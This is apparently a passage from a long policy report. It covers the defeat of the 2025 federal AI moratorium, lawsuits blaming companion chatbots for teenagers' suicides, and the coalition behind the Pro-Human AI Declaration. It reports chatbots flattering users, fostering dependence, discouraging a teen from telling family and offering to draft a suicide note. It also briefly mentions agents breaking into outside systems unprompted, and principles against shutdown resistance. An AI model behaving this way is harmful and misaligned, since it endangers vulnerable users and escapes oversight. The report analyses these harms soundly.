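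Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Cruz proposed adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which records no names, and that Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. The leaders may therefore have preferred no count at all and settled for near-unanimity when she insisted. If so, the vote would still have saved face, but it would not have been the planned signal that Chilson described.

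Public statements allow a rough count of Republican opponents before the collapse. Blackburn and Collins sponsored the amendment. Hawley promised on Bannon's podcast on 24 June to get the clause removed, and Paul said two days later he would support an amendment to remove it. *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (Texas Tribune, 2025) reports both statements and lists Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the most ardent opponents. *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'* (Gross, 2025) adds Jerry Moran of Kansas to the expected votes against.

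Other senators were undecided. PYMNTS's *Opposition To Proposed 10-year Ban On State AI Regs Growing More Intense* (2025) reports that Jim Banks of Indiana was "torn" and that John Curtis of Utah disliked federal restrictions on states but had not made up his mind. The Washington Examiner's *AI provision in 'big, beautiful bill' splits Republicans* reports that John Kennedy of Louisiana was "still listening" in early June. Cornyn, Cramer and Scott had expressed concerns or sympathy for states' rights but had not committed either way.

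| Position before the collapse | Republican senators | Votes for removal, with all 47 Democrats and allied independents |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored removal or promised to support it | Blackburn, Collins, Hawley, Paul | 51 |
| Reported as opponents | Johnson, Moran | 53 |
| Undecided or concerned | Banks, Cornyn, Cramer, Curtis, Kennedy, Scott | 59 |

*Each row's total includes the senators in the rows above it.*

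The best estimate is that four to six Republicans opposed the clause, which would have produced a vote of 51–49 to 53–47 for removal. About 46 of the 52 Republicans who voted to remove the clause had not publicly opposed it. Kohler (2025), in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*, also treats the result as a near miss. As late as 26 June, Thune expected some version of the clause to stay in the bill.

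How much Blackburn mattered also depends on the positions of Johnson and Moran. Nguyen counted neither among the opponents when she described the Senate as split 50–50 that evening. If both would have opposed the five-year compromise, then they, Hawley, Paul and the 47 Democrats and independents had 51 votes without Blackburn. If the compromise had satisfied them, the opponents needed her. Both sides acted that day as though the opponents needed her vote.

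### What changed Blackburn's mind

Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) describes Tennessee's AI laws and children's online safety as Blackburn's main motives. These motives explain why Cruz had to bargain with her, but they had also led her to accept the deal. Transformer, citing Politico, reports that she accepted it partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance the Kids Online Safety Act. Her aims did not change between Sunday and Monday, so either she had come to doubt that the text would serve them or supporting it had become harder.

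The first possible explanation credits the AI safety groups. Arnold and Bullock had argued within hours of the deal that it would probably fail to protect the ELVIS Act, and other groups repeated the point on Monday. Advocates' warnings about broadband money had already brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Transformer judged that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the work of Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Institute for Law & AI and others.

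This explanation is weakest in linking the commentary to Blackburn. Transformer does not quote her or her staff on the commentary, so the only evidence for the link is the commentary's timing and how closely its argument matched her concerns. Gross reports a somewhat different objection, that the compromise did not go as far as the Kids Online Safety Act in letting states protect children.

Bannon and Davis could have made the deal politically riskier for Blackburn, and Bannon's promise of support could have made it safer for her to leave. Their broadcast and Bannon's call came before the first sign that she was wavering, but so did the legal commentary, so the timing doesn't favor either explanation. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* reports that Thierer thought hostility to large technology firms was "the differentiating factor". This is useful testimony from the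 losing side, but it concerns Republicans in general, not Blackburn's decision. Nguyen went further and treated the 52 Republican votes as a demonstration of populist power, although most of them were cast for party unity if Chilson is right.

The legal and populist campaigns may also have depended on each other. Davis told Bannon that the compromise was worse than the original, even though it shortened the ban and named more exemptions. The burden test may explain his complaint. Arnold and Bullock had warned that the test might remove protection from some general laws that the earlier text would have spared, such as those on facial recognition and data protection. Nguyen does not say where Davis got his view, but the argument that the exemptions were defective gave populists a reason to reopen a question that Bannon had considered settled. Their audience, in turn, gave the argument political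 weight.

### States' rights and the breadth of the ban

Federalism was the most consistent Republican objection. Johnson wanted to "let the states experiment", according to *GOP squares off over AI ban*, a newsletter from The Hill, and he distrusted Congress's ability to write AI laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) describes the whole dispute as one about the balance between national and local authority.

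But these senators had held that view for weeks. In early June, Paul disliked the clause but told reporters, "I doubt it's gonna change." States' rights explains why the moratorium began the final day with few votes to spare, but not why Blackburn backed out of a deal she had accepted the night before.

Objections on principle were also hard to separate from concern for particular state laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, called the clause "federal overreach" and objected that it would stop Texas from enforcing its new protections against AI-generated child pornography. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that she expected a long wait before the Texas legislature could respond, because it meets every two years and had just finished its session.

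The ban drew more such objections because it was so broad. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that it would probably displace more than 200 state laws, according to Obsolete. In statements to the Senate Commerce Committee, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety supported keeping state rules on self-driving cars, and the dockworkers' union expressed fears about automation in ports. These groups could all demand the removal of the same clause without caring about each other's laws. The ban's length mattered less, since shortening it from ten years to five did not save it.

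Accounts that focus on Republicans can also overlook the importance of the other 47 votes. Mowshowitz wrote that all the important opposition came from the Republican side, but the Republican defectors could win only because the Democrats held together, which they had not done over SB 1047. The political consultant who spoke to Obsolete said that putting the moratorium in a Trump bill made it harder for national Democrats to oppose AI regulation. So the budget process that let supporters avoid a 60-vote threshold also discouraged Democrats from helping them.

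Removing the moratorium required 51 votes, and perhaps 51 to 53 were available, so several causes could each have been necessary for its defeat. The moratorium might have survived if a few Democrats had defected, if Hawley had accepted it, or if Blackburn had believed the exemptions would work. The evidence indicates that AI safety groups contributed substantially to Blackburn's doubts about the exemptions, but it does not show that a majority of senators shared the groups' own concerns.

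### Would a narrower ban have passed?

Transformer saw the moratorium's defeat as a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety, a discouraging conclusion for catastrophic-risk advocates. If the moratorium had covered only SB 1047-style laws on extreme risks, it wrote, "I bet it would have passed."

Blackburn's conduct is the best evidence that a ban limited to frontier-model laws might have passed. She accepted a deal she believed would spare laws on children and artists, although it still restricted state laws aimed at AI models. The narrower ban would not have affected the ELVIS Act, so lawyers could not have told her that it did. It was also a realistic option, since TechNet had asked for roughly that. Governors would have had no catastrophic-risk statutes of their own to defend, and many of the groups that campaigned in June would have had less reason to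 do so.

Some Republican objections would have applied equally to the narrower ban. It would have helped the largest AI companies most directly, which was Hawley's complaint, and it would still have imposed federal limits on what states could do, which was Paul's and Johnson's. If those three had joined all 47 Democrats and independents, an amendment to remove the ban would have tied 50–50, one vote short of passing. Either Collins or Moran could then have supplied the 51st vote.

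The bill also faced an obstacle in the House. Greene had said she would not vote "for the development of skynet", the hostile machine intelligence in the *Terminator* films, and a ban on frontier-model laws would not have addressed that objection. If she alone had switched her vote in the final House tally, the bill would still have passed by 217 to 215, but a second defection would have produced a tie and defeated it.

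Later events offer only indirect evidence of how Congress would have treated a ban on frontier-model laws alone. An attempt to put preemption in the annual defence bill failed in December 2025, but it too lacked a meaningful federal standard, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. Blackburn would probably have accepted a ban limited to frontier-model laws in June 2025. Transformer's larger claim, that such a ban would have passed, is plausible but unproven.

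### Blocking a bill and passing one

Catastrophic risk played little part in the public argument. Mowshowitz thought such worries had probably influenced people in the background, but wrote that almost nobody voiced them, with the podcast host Joe Rogan as an exception. Greene also voiced them. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that urges caution about the technology, planned advertisements for conservative audiences recalling warnings by Cruz and others about superhuman AI "going rogue". But Americans for Responsible Innovation explained its lobbying to The Texas Tribune in terms of jobs, online safety and consumer protection.

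Mowshowitz did not think this was dishonest, because people trying to defeat a bad proposal could point out every problem with it, including ones that were not their main concern. He argued that people trying to pass a bill need to explain what they want it to do and why, although they can also offer reasons to those with other concerns. A commenter on the post thought the episode more naturally taught the opposite lesson, that supporters of a good bill should add whatever would attract a large coalition.

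The commenter was right that a range of concerns had brought in votes, but opponents only had to prefer existing law to the moratorium. As Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." Johnson did not want a federal standard at that point. Cantwell hoped to negotiate a new federal framework, and Blackburn wanted federal laws on children's safety and privacy that would themselves preempt state law. All three could vote to remove the moratorium, but they could not all have supported the same replacement.

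A new federal law would also need more votes than removing the clause required, usually 60 in the Senate, as well as the agreement of the House and the president. Blackburn gave up a possible route to such a law when she left the deal. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that her withdrawal had "frozen whatever momentum was left" behind the Kids Online Safety Act. Blackburn said she was still committed to working with Cruz, whose committee would decide which technology bills to take up next.

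## Companion chatbots and minors as a political issue

Megan Garcia's lawsuit was the best-known American case blaming a chatbot for a child's death when the Senate voted on the moratorium. Over the next eleven weeks, Reuters revealed Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a California family sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry, and three parents testified before a Senate subcommittee. Child-safety advocates who had campaigned about social media for years now had chatbots to campaign about as well. Some chatbot makers were frontier developers that catastrophic-risk advocates also wanted to regulate.

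### How a chatbot can come to harm a minor

Character.AI, the service in Garcia's lawsuit, lets people chat with characters, most of them created by other users. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but some teenagers confide in it as they would in a friend, which makes it a companion chatbot in practice. Families describe a similar path to harm in both products, which begins with how the models are trained.

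Developers train a language model first to predict text and then to give answers that people prefer. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the second stage can teach the model to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it made the model too flattering. The company thought one cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Agreeing too readily does little damage in an answer about homework, but it is dangerous when a teenager describes life as meaningless.

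It is disputed whether companies deliberately encourage users to depend on their chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users dependent on it, with a human-like manner, constant validation and repeated invitations to keep talking. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention". But The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. The paper is evidence that OpenAI had a commercial interest in users' social lives, but not that its engineers trained the model to isolate anyone.

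A lasting persona can turn separate chats into something like a relationship. A Character.AI character keeps the same name and personality between chats, and ChatGPT can store personal details from earlier conversations. According to the Raines, Adam told ChatGPT that he was close only to it and his brother. They allege it replied that his brother knew only the side Adam let him see, but that it had seen everything and was still his friend.

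Companies need to know which users are minors to treat them differently, but in 2025 the main services relied largely on the age people gave when they signed up. In a test of ChatGPT that Fortune (2025) described in August, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and judged more than half of 1,200 responses harmful. They chose prompts likely to produce harmful answers, so the result shows how easily a child could get such answers but doesn't measure how often children do.

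The last safeguard is the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests and direct people to help. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that this training can weaken in long conversations. The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. Many safety tests would miss this problem. In another study that month, researchers asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times per chatbot, but Fortune notes that they did not test extended conversations, which are common among young people who use chatbots as companions.

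OpenAI described a partial remedy in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The company had begun keeping short, temporary notes on serious warning signs for ChatGPT to consider in later chats. It also trained the model to reinterpret apparently harmless requests in light of what the user had said earlier. In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so these percentages do not show how often the model still fails.

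### Garcia's lawsuit and Character.AI

In October 2024, eight months after her son Sewell Setzer III died, Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, and Google. She alleged that Sewell died by suicide as a result of long and intimate exchanges with the service's chatbots. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) recounts that both founders had just returned to Google in a $2.7 billion deal. That deal brought one of the largest technology firms into a case about a start-up, although Google denied having designed or managed the app.

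Other families also sued. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, a December 2024 lawsuit in Texas alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had told a 17-year-old that killing his parents was a reasonable response to their limits on his time online.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product in claims about its design, but not in claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the facts the plaintiff alleges are true, so Conway made no finding about why Sewell died.

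Her ruling mattered because American law is tougher on products than on services. Under strict product liability, a family has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A George Mason University (2026) presentation on chatbot liability summarises the possible consequences and cites a Politico writer's description of the ruling as AI's "Big Tobacco Moment".

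The comparison with tobacco was premature because Garcia and the defendants settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. Court filings in January 2026 disclosed an agreement, though Dupré dates the settlement to 2025.

Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, a much bigger step than adding warnings. On 12 October 2026 the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy to find a buyer under court supervision. It expected to finish the sale by late November or early December, and planned to wind down the service if nobody made a suitable offer. Disney had agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational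 woes*.

The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and Dupré adds that it had struggled to make money, so the lawsuits were one cause among several. Still, the start-up, once worth more than $1 billion, excluded minors from its main activity and then went bankrupt without losing a trial over a child's death.

### Meta's rules, the Raine lawsuit and the Senate hearing

The most politically damaging document was Meta's internal guide to acceptable chatbot behaviour, which Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published on 14 August 2025. The guide ran to more than 200 pages, and the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. One passage allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, though the guide prohibited some more explicit sexual descriptions of children under 13.

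Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. The guide contained no data on how many children had received such messages or how the messages affected them. But the public could understand it without an expert's help, and Meta could not blame a malfunction, because its own staff had permitted such messages in writing.

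Josh Hawley, who had helped defeat the moratorium six weeks earlier, announced a Senate investigation the next day, and Marsha Blackburn supported one. Meta later said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it developed a new version.

The Raines sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see signs of his plans, and offered to draft a suicide note. According to their original complaint, as reported by Fortune (2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If those figures are right, OpenAI could have known Adam was at risk, because it had automated warnings during the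 conversations.

According to Ostrovsky (2025) in TIME, the family changed its theory of the case in October from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. The amended complaint focuses on OpenAI's written instructions for its models. It alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, that OpenAI instructed it in May 2024 to stay in such conversations, and that OpenAI removed the subject from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. The family says Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April.

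OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to respond to such messages with empathy, while withholding instructions for self-harm and directing people to help. Both sides therefore describe a model that OpenAI designed to keep talking sympathetically, but they disagree about the motive and about whether this approach made Adam's death more likely. Some clinicians would object to a flat refusal, which could leave a distressed teenager with no response.

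In a November 2025 filing quoted by Futurism, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that Adam had described reaching out to people he trusted and being ignored. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". OpenAI had meanwhile introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents when its systems detect that a teenager may be in distress.

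On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested companion chatbots, enforced age limits, made money from engagement and handled personal data. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which does not require it to suspect a company of breaking the law. All three commissioners who voted for the orders were Republicans, while the Trump administration was otherwise trying to reduce AI regulation.

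Five days later Hawley chaired a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime. Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified, as did a Texas mother who appeared as Jane Doe and described her son's decline while he used Character.AI. Raine told senators that a homework helper had become his son's confidant and then a "suicide coach". The hearing put three families in front of members of both parties, who could respond without settling any question about advanced AI. The companies could not cross-examine the parents, and the senators were not deciding who was liable. The same day, Altman announced that OpenAI was building a system to estimate users' ages and would try to contact the parents of a minor with suicidal thoughts.

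### The OpenAI lawsuits in late 2026

By the beginning of December 2026, the Raine case had not reached trial and had become part of a much larger proceeding. California's courts decided in the first half of the year to coordinate lawsuits from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. The proceeding started with 12 cases. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, as Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports.

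The main legal dispute is still whether a chatbot is a product or a service, the question Judge Conway faced in Florida. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and therefore not subject to strict product liability. The Raines argue that it is a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) sets out this argument. Even if Judge Schulman agrees with the Raines, they will still have to prove that a defect caused Adam's death.

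One of the newer cases bears on whether OpenAI's changes worked. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, eight months after the company promised stronger safeguards. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas without prompting, and did not end the conversation when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the chats had led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. OpenAI announced its new method for tracking risk across conversations three weeks after Mathias died.

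Minors are only some of the alleged victims in the ChatGPT product liability cases. The lawyers who asked for the cases to be coordinated discussed eight in detail, and five of those concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A law that protected only minors would therefore have covered two of the five.

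The claims have also spread beyond suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a proposed class action, filed in October 2026, over OpenAI's collection of children's data. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week.

### What surveys and studies can establish

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot, but survey estimates of how many treat one as a companion vary widely. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 for *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*. It found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so every day. ChatGPT had been used by 59%, and Character.AI by 9%. Pew later reported from the same survey that 12% had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

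*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a Common Sense Media report, found much higher figures in a survey of 1,060 teenagers of the same ages in April and May 2025. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. These figures are hard to reconcile with Pew's 9% for Character.AI unless many respondents were thinking of general assistants such as ChatGPT. Common Sense Media was campaigning for restrictions on companion chatbots, but the research organisation NORC conducted the survey, and question wording probably explains more of the gap than bias does.

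*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) covers only mental health advice. Of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those who had, about two thirds did so at least monthly, and 93% found the advice helpful. That last figure supports the companies' case, because many young people cannot easily get professional care. But it is weak evidence of benefit, since users would also give good ratings to a chatbot that flattered them.

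The surveys each measured chatbot use at a single point in time, so they cannot show how chatbots affected users. Loneliness may lead teenagers to use chatbots, so heavy use could correlate with distress even if the chatbots had no effect or helped a little.

Experiments can help separate cause from correlation, but the most relevant one studied adults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to different types of ChatGPT conversation for four weeks. Those who chose to spend more time with it each day tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. This finding is still a correlation, because the study randomised the type of conversation and not the amount of use. The study was also short compared with the seven months that Adam Raine used ChatGPT.

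In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people a week, out of roughly 800 million users of all ages. But suicidal thoughts are common among teenagers anyway. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of American high-school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. When most teenagers use chatbots, some who die by suicide will have confided in one, whether or not the chatbot contributed to their death.

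Better evidence would come from following similar teenagers with and without access to companion chatbots. Character.AI's exclusion of minors in November 2025 created one possible comparison, although its young users could move to another service. Transcripts from the lawsuits can show that a chatbot broke its developer's own rules at a dangerous moment, which may be enough to justify fixing it, but they cannot establish whether the teenager would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently.

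### Why the issue attracts allies

Legislators do not usually wait for that kind of proof before regulating a product for children. Unlike SB 1047's supporters, Garcia and Raine could describe the deaths of their sons, show what the chatbots had written and name the companies they held responsible. Senators who thought talk of human extinction was absurd could still support them.

In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compares chatbots to car seats. A manufacturer has to test a new seat and cannot sell it if a child would fly through the windscreen. His group wanted California to require safety audits of AI products for children. The comparison puts the burden of proof on the company before it sells anything, as SB 1047's supporters wanted to do for the most capable models. It is less helpful on how to run the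 test, because a crash takes a fraction of a second and engineers can repeat it, while the failures OpenAI described may appear only after weeks of conversation with one particular person.

Campaigners could also draw on existing organisations. Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether and Mothers Against Media Addiction already knew the relevant legislators from their work on social media. The Social Media Victims Law Center, originally set up for social media cases, as its name suggests, now represents families in the OpenAI litigation. Bernard and Hendrix see the same continuity in the legal arguments, since the cases against Meta had already included accusations that it manipulated users to increase engagement and collected children's data without proper consent. Those cases led to a $17 billion settlement with the states in August 2026, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion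 settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

Casey Mock, a former Amazon lobbyist who teaches technology policy at Duke University, argued in November 2025 that state officials had watched Washington respond too slowly to social media and did not intend to wait again (*Tomorrow's Mess*, republished by the National Education Policy Center). This helps explain why a proposal to stop states from acting provoked parents' groups that had shown little interest in AI policy a year before.

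How useful these allies are to catastrophic-risk advocates depends on which remedy they win. Weiss thinks testing products for harm before release could also reveal whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or might escape human control. He credits concern for children with having "caused safety to become a conversation in AI". Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, points out that adults are vulnerable to flattery and manipulation too, so rules on how companies design their models would protect everyone. On the technical side, OpenAI has suggested that its methods for noticing danger across a long series of chats might later help with biological and cyber risks.

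A ban on companion chatbots for minors could remove a product from children's phones without requiring developers to test their most capable models for other risks. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that he worried about a patchwork of laws, each aimed at a different risk. He would prefer federal transparency and auditing rules for frontier developers, with audits that cover dangers to children along with other risks.

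## Hostility to large technology firms and the groups that joined it to AI safety

The parents who sued chatbot makers blamed particular products, but people who distrust a company may want limits on everything it builds, including models that no child will use. By 2026 several new groups were trying to turn anger at these companies into support for rules on the most capable AI. Critics close to the industry accused one of the groups, Humans First, of faking a popular movement.

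### Complaints on the right

The oldest complaint is about online moderation. Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, became chair of Humans First in April 2026. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quotes her attacking the "Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" and who, she said, now wanted to develop dangerous AI unhindered. The complaint about moderation gives conservatives a reason to distrust the developers, but not to think the technology is dangerous.

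Her opponents had the same grievance. David Sacks, then one of the White House's leading AI advisers, called Humans First "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. The Dossier's newsletter article *Astroturf and EA Dollars* explains the fear behind that phrase, that whoever enforces AI safety standards could also control what AI says.

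Steve Bannon and Mike Davis called the 2025 moratorium an "AI amnesty", complaining that Congress was excusing rich companies from the law. Janet Kelly, who runs the conservative coalition Alliance for a Better Future, used the same word in March 2026 when she accused technology firms of spending millions to win "regulatory and legal amnesty", according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. People can oppose an amnesty without wanting any new law, so the slogan worked better against the moratorium than it would in support of a bill on frontier models.

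The states' rights argument has the same limit, because it protects a state that does nothing about AI as much as one that regulates it. In November 2025 Marjorie Taylor Greene wrote that states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else" (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). That principle is also hard to reconcile with the federal approval of powerful models that Bannon and Kremer requested six months later, unless the federal law leaves state laws in place.

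Social conservatives were more concerned with family and work. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Weigel that Trump needed to hear from child-safety campaigners, religious Americans and workers. Bannon had warned his audience for more than a year that AI could devastate employment. On the populist right, protecting American workers also means restricting immigration. Woolf describes strong opposition among Trump's supporters to the visas that technology firms use to hire skilled foreigners. In October 2026, Humans First included visa restrictions and export controls in its "America First AI Policy" platform, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026).

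The religious argument is the most distinctive. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that it starts from the belief that God created people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. He called this "the crux of what is going on on the right". Joe Allen, a writer who covered technology for Bannon's podcast, said that building something greater than the human mind, "a de facto God", was among the most blasphemous things anyone could attempt.

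Allen and Bannon direct much of this criticism at transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond their natural limits. Bannon has accused AI executives of seeking "eternal life" and called them the four horsemen of the apocalypse. Allen told Salon that he didn't think Bannon meant the horsemen literally, but said Bannon was more literal when he called transhumanism a blasphemy.

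Catastrophic-risk advocates can agree with Allen that nobody should build superhuman AI now, but for different reasons. Many of them would accept such a system once its makers could show that they controlled it. Proof of safety would not answer the objection that creating it is blasphemous. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen was never convinced that AI would destroy humanity, but he thought the warnings were compelling enough to build a movement on.

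Other Christians want much less. In May 2025, a group of ministers wrote to the White House asking for the AI revolution to keep "accelerating responsibly". One of them, Jeff Grenell, who trains pastors, tells his students that they may use AI to write the outline of a sermon but not the manuscript.

### Complaints on the left

Critics on the left more often begin with corporate power. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, told Weigel that the AI industry "controls this White House". The AI Now Institute had similarly complained about concentrated control of the technology. Both want to reduce the companies' power, whether or not their models are dangerous.

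Unions are concerned with who decides how employers use AI. In a statement attached to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the country's largest union federation, calls for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. The institute also rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable and stresses how much hands-on work the technology cannot replace. Catastrophic-risk advocates, by contrast, usually argue that AI will soon be able to do almost everything.

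Consumer groups want companies to prove that their products are safe and to pay for harm they cause. JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded, accused the industry of releasing powerful systems, fighting regulation and then asking for help with the resulting dangers. The investor Roger McNamee, a critic of Silicon Valley, told Woolf that since the Reagan era corporations had come to expect the benefits of humanity "without any of the responsibilities".

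Populists on the right could agree with most of that. Some critics of the industry disagree more sharply with catastrophic-risk advocates, because they think the industry's warnings about extinction are advertising. McNamee said companies started talking about doom because they needed to raise trillions of dollars, and that a statistical process applied to stored data could not threaten human existence. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Salon that talk of superintelligence helps companies raise money, though he also thought human-level AI might arrive sooner than he had expected.

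Both men spoke in 2025. A warning about loss of control can be true even if a company profits from it, and such warnings became harder to dismiss as a sales pitch in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems without anyone telling them to.

Some disagreements were over issues other than AI. When Humans First helped stage a protest against a data centre in New Jersey in July 2026, several progressives told the local organiser, Renee Spaziani, that they feared the group supported causes they strongly opposed, including immigration enforcement and restrictions on women's rights. Spaziani went ahead with the protest, and told Transformer that her own focus was stopping the data centre.

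### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute tried to put these complaints in one document. Its co-founder Max Tegmark invited participants to New Orleans, according to The Verge, and about 90 political and civic leaders met there in January 2026. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers could not attend but helped draft the document. The institute published it, with 33 principles, on 4 March in a release titled *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026).

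Each part of the alliance can find its own demands among the principles:

- Catastrophic-risk advocates got a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The signers also want off-switches, and no systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down.
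- Child-safety advocates got testing of chatbots before release, as with drugs, for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. Companies could not exploit children through emotional attachment.
- Critics of corporate power got opposition to AI monopolies, government bailouts and any use of AI to escape legal liability.
- Religious and family groups got a defence of family and faith communities and a ban on legal personhood for AI.

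One principle addresses both child safety and catastrophic risk by calling for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

The first organisations to support the declaration included the Institute for Family Studies, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Public Citizen, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Parents RISE! and the Progressive Democrats of America. Individual signatories include Bannon, Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The declaration's website now lists 908 individuals and 313 organisations.

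The word "replace" helped unite the signers. In the preamble, they condemn a "race to replace" people as caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decision-making roles. A union can read that as a warning about unemployment, a parent as one about chatbots replacing friends, and a catastrophic-risk advocate as one about losing control of AI. Toscano read it as opposition to a "transhumanist project" against the human person and the family.

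The signers could agree on so much partly because they left the hardest questions open. The principles don't establish who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or whether Congress or the states should make the rules, which had been the central dispute over the moratorium. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute endorsed only "the spirit of the Principles" and added its own list of labour policies. To become a bill, the declaration would need definitions, an enforcement agency and a decision about state law, and each would probably draw objections from some signers.

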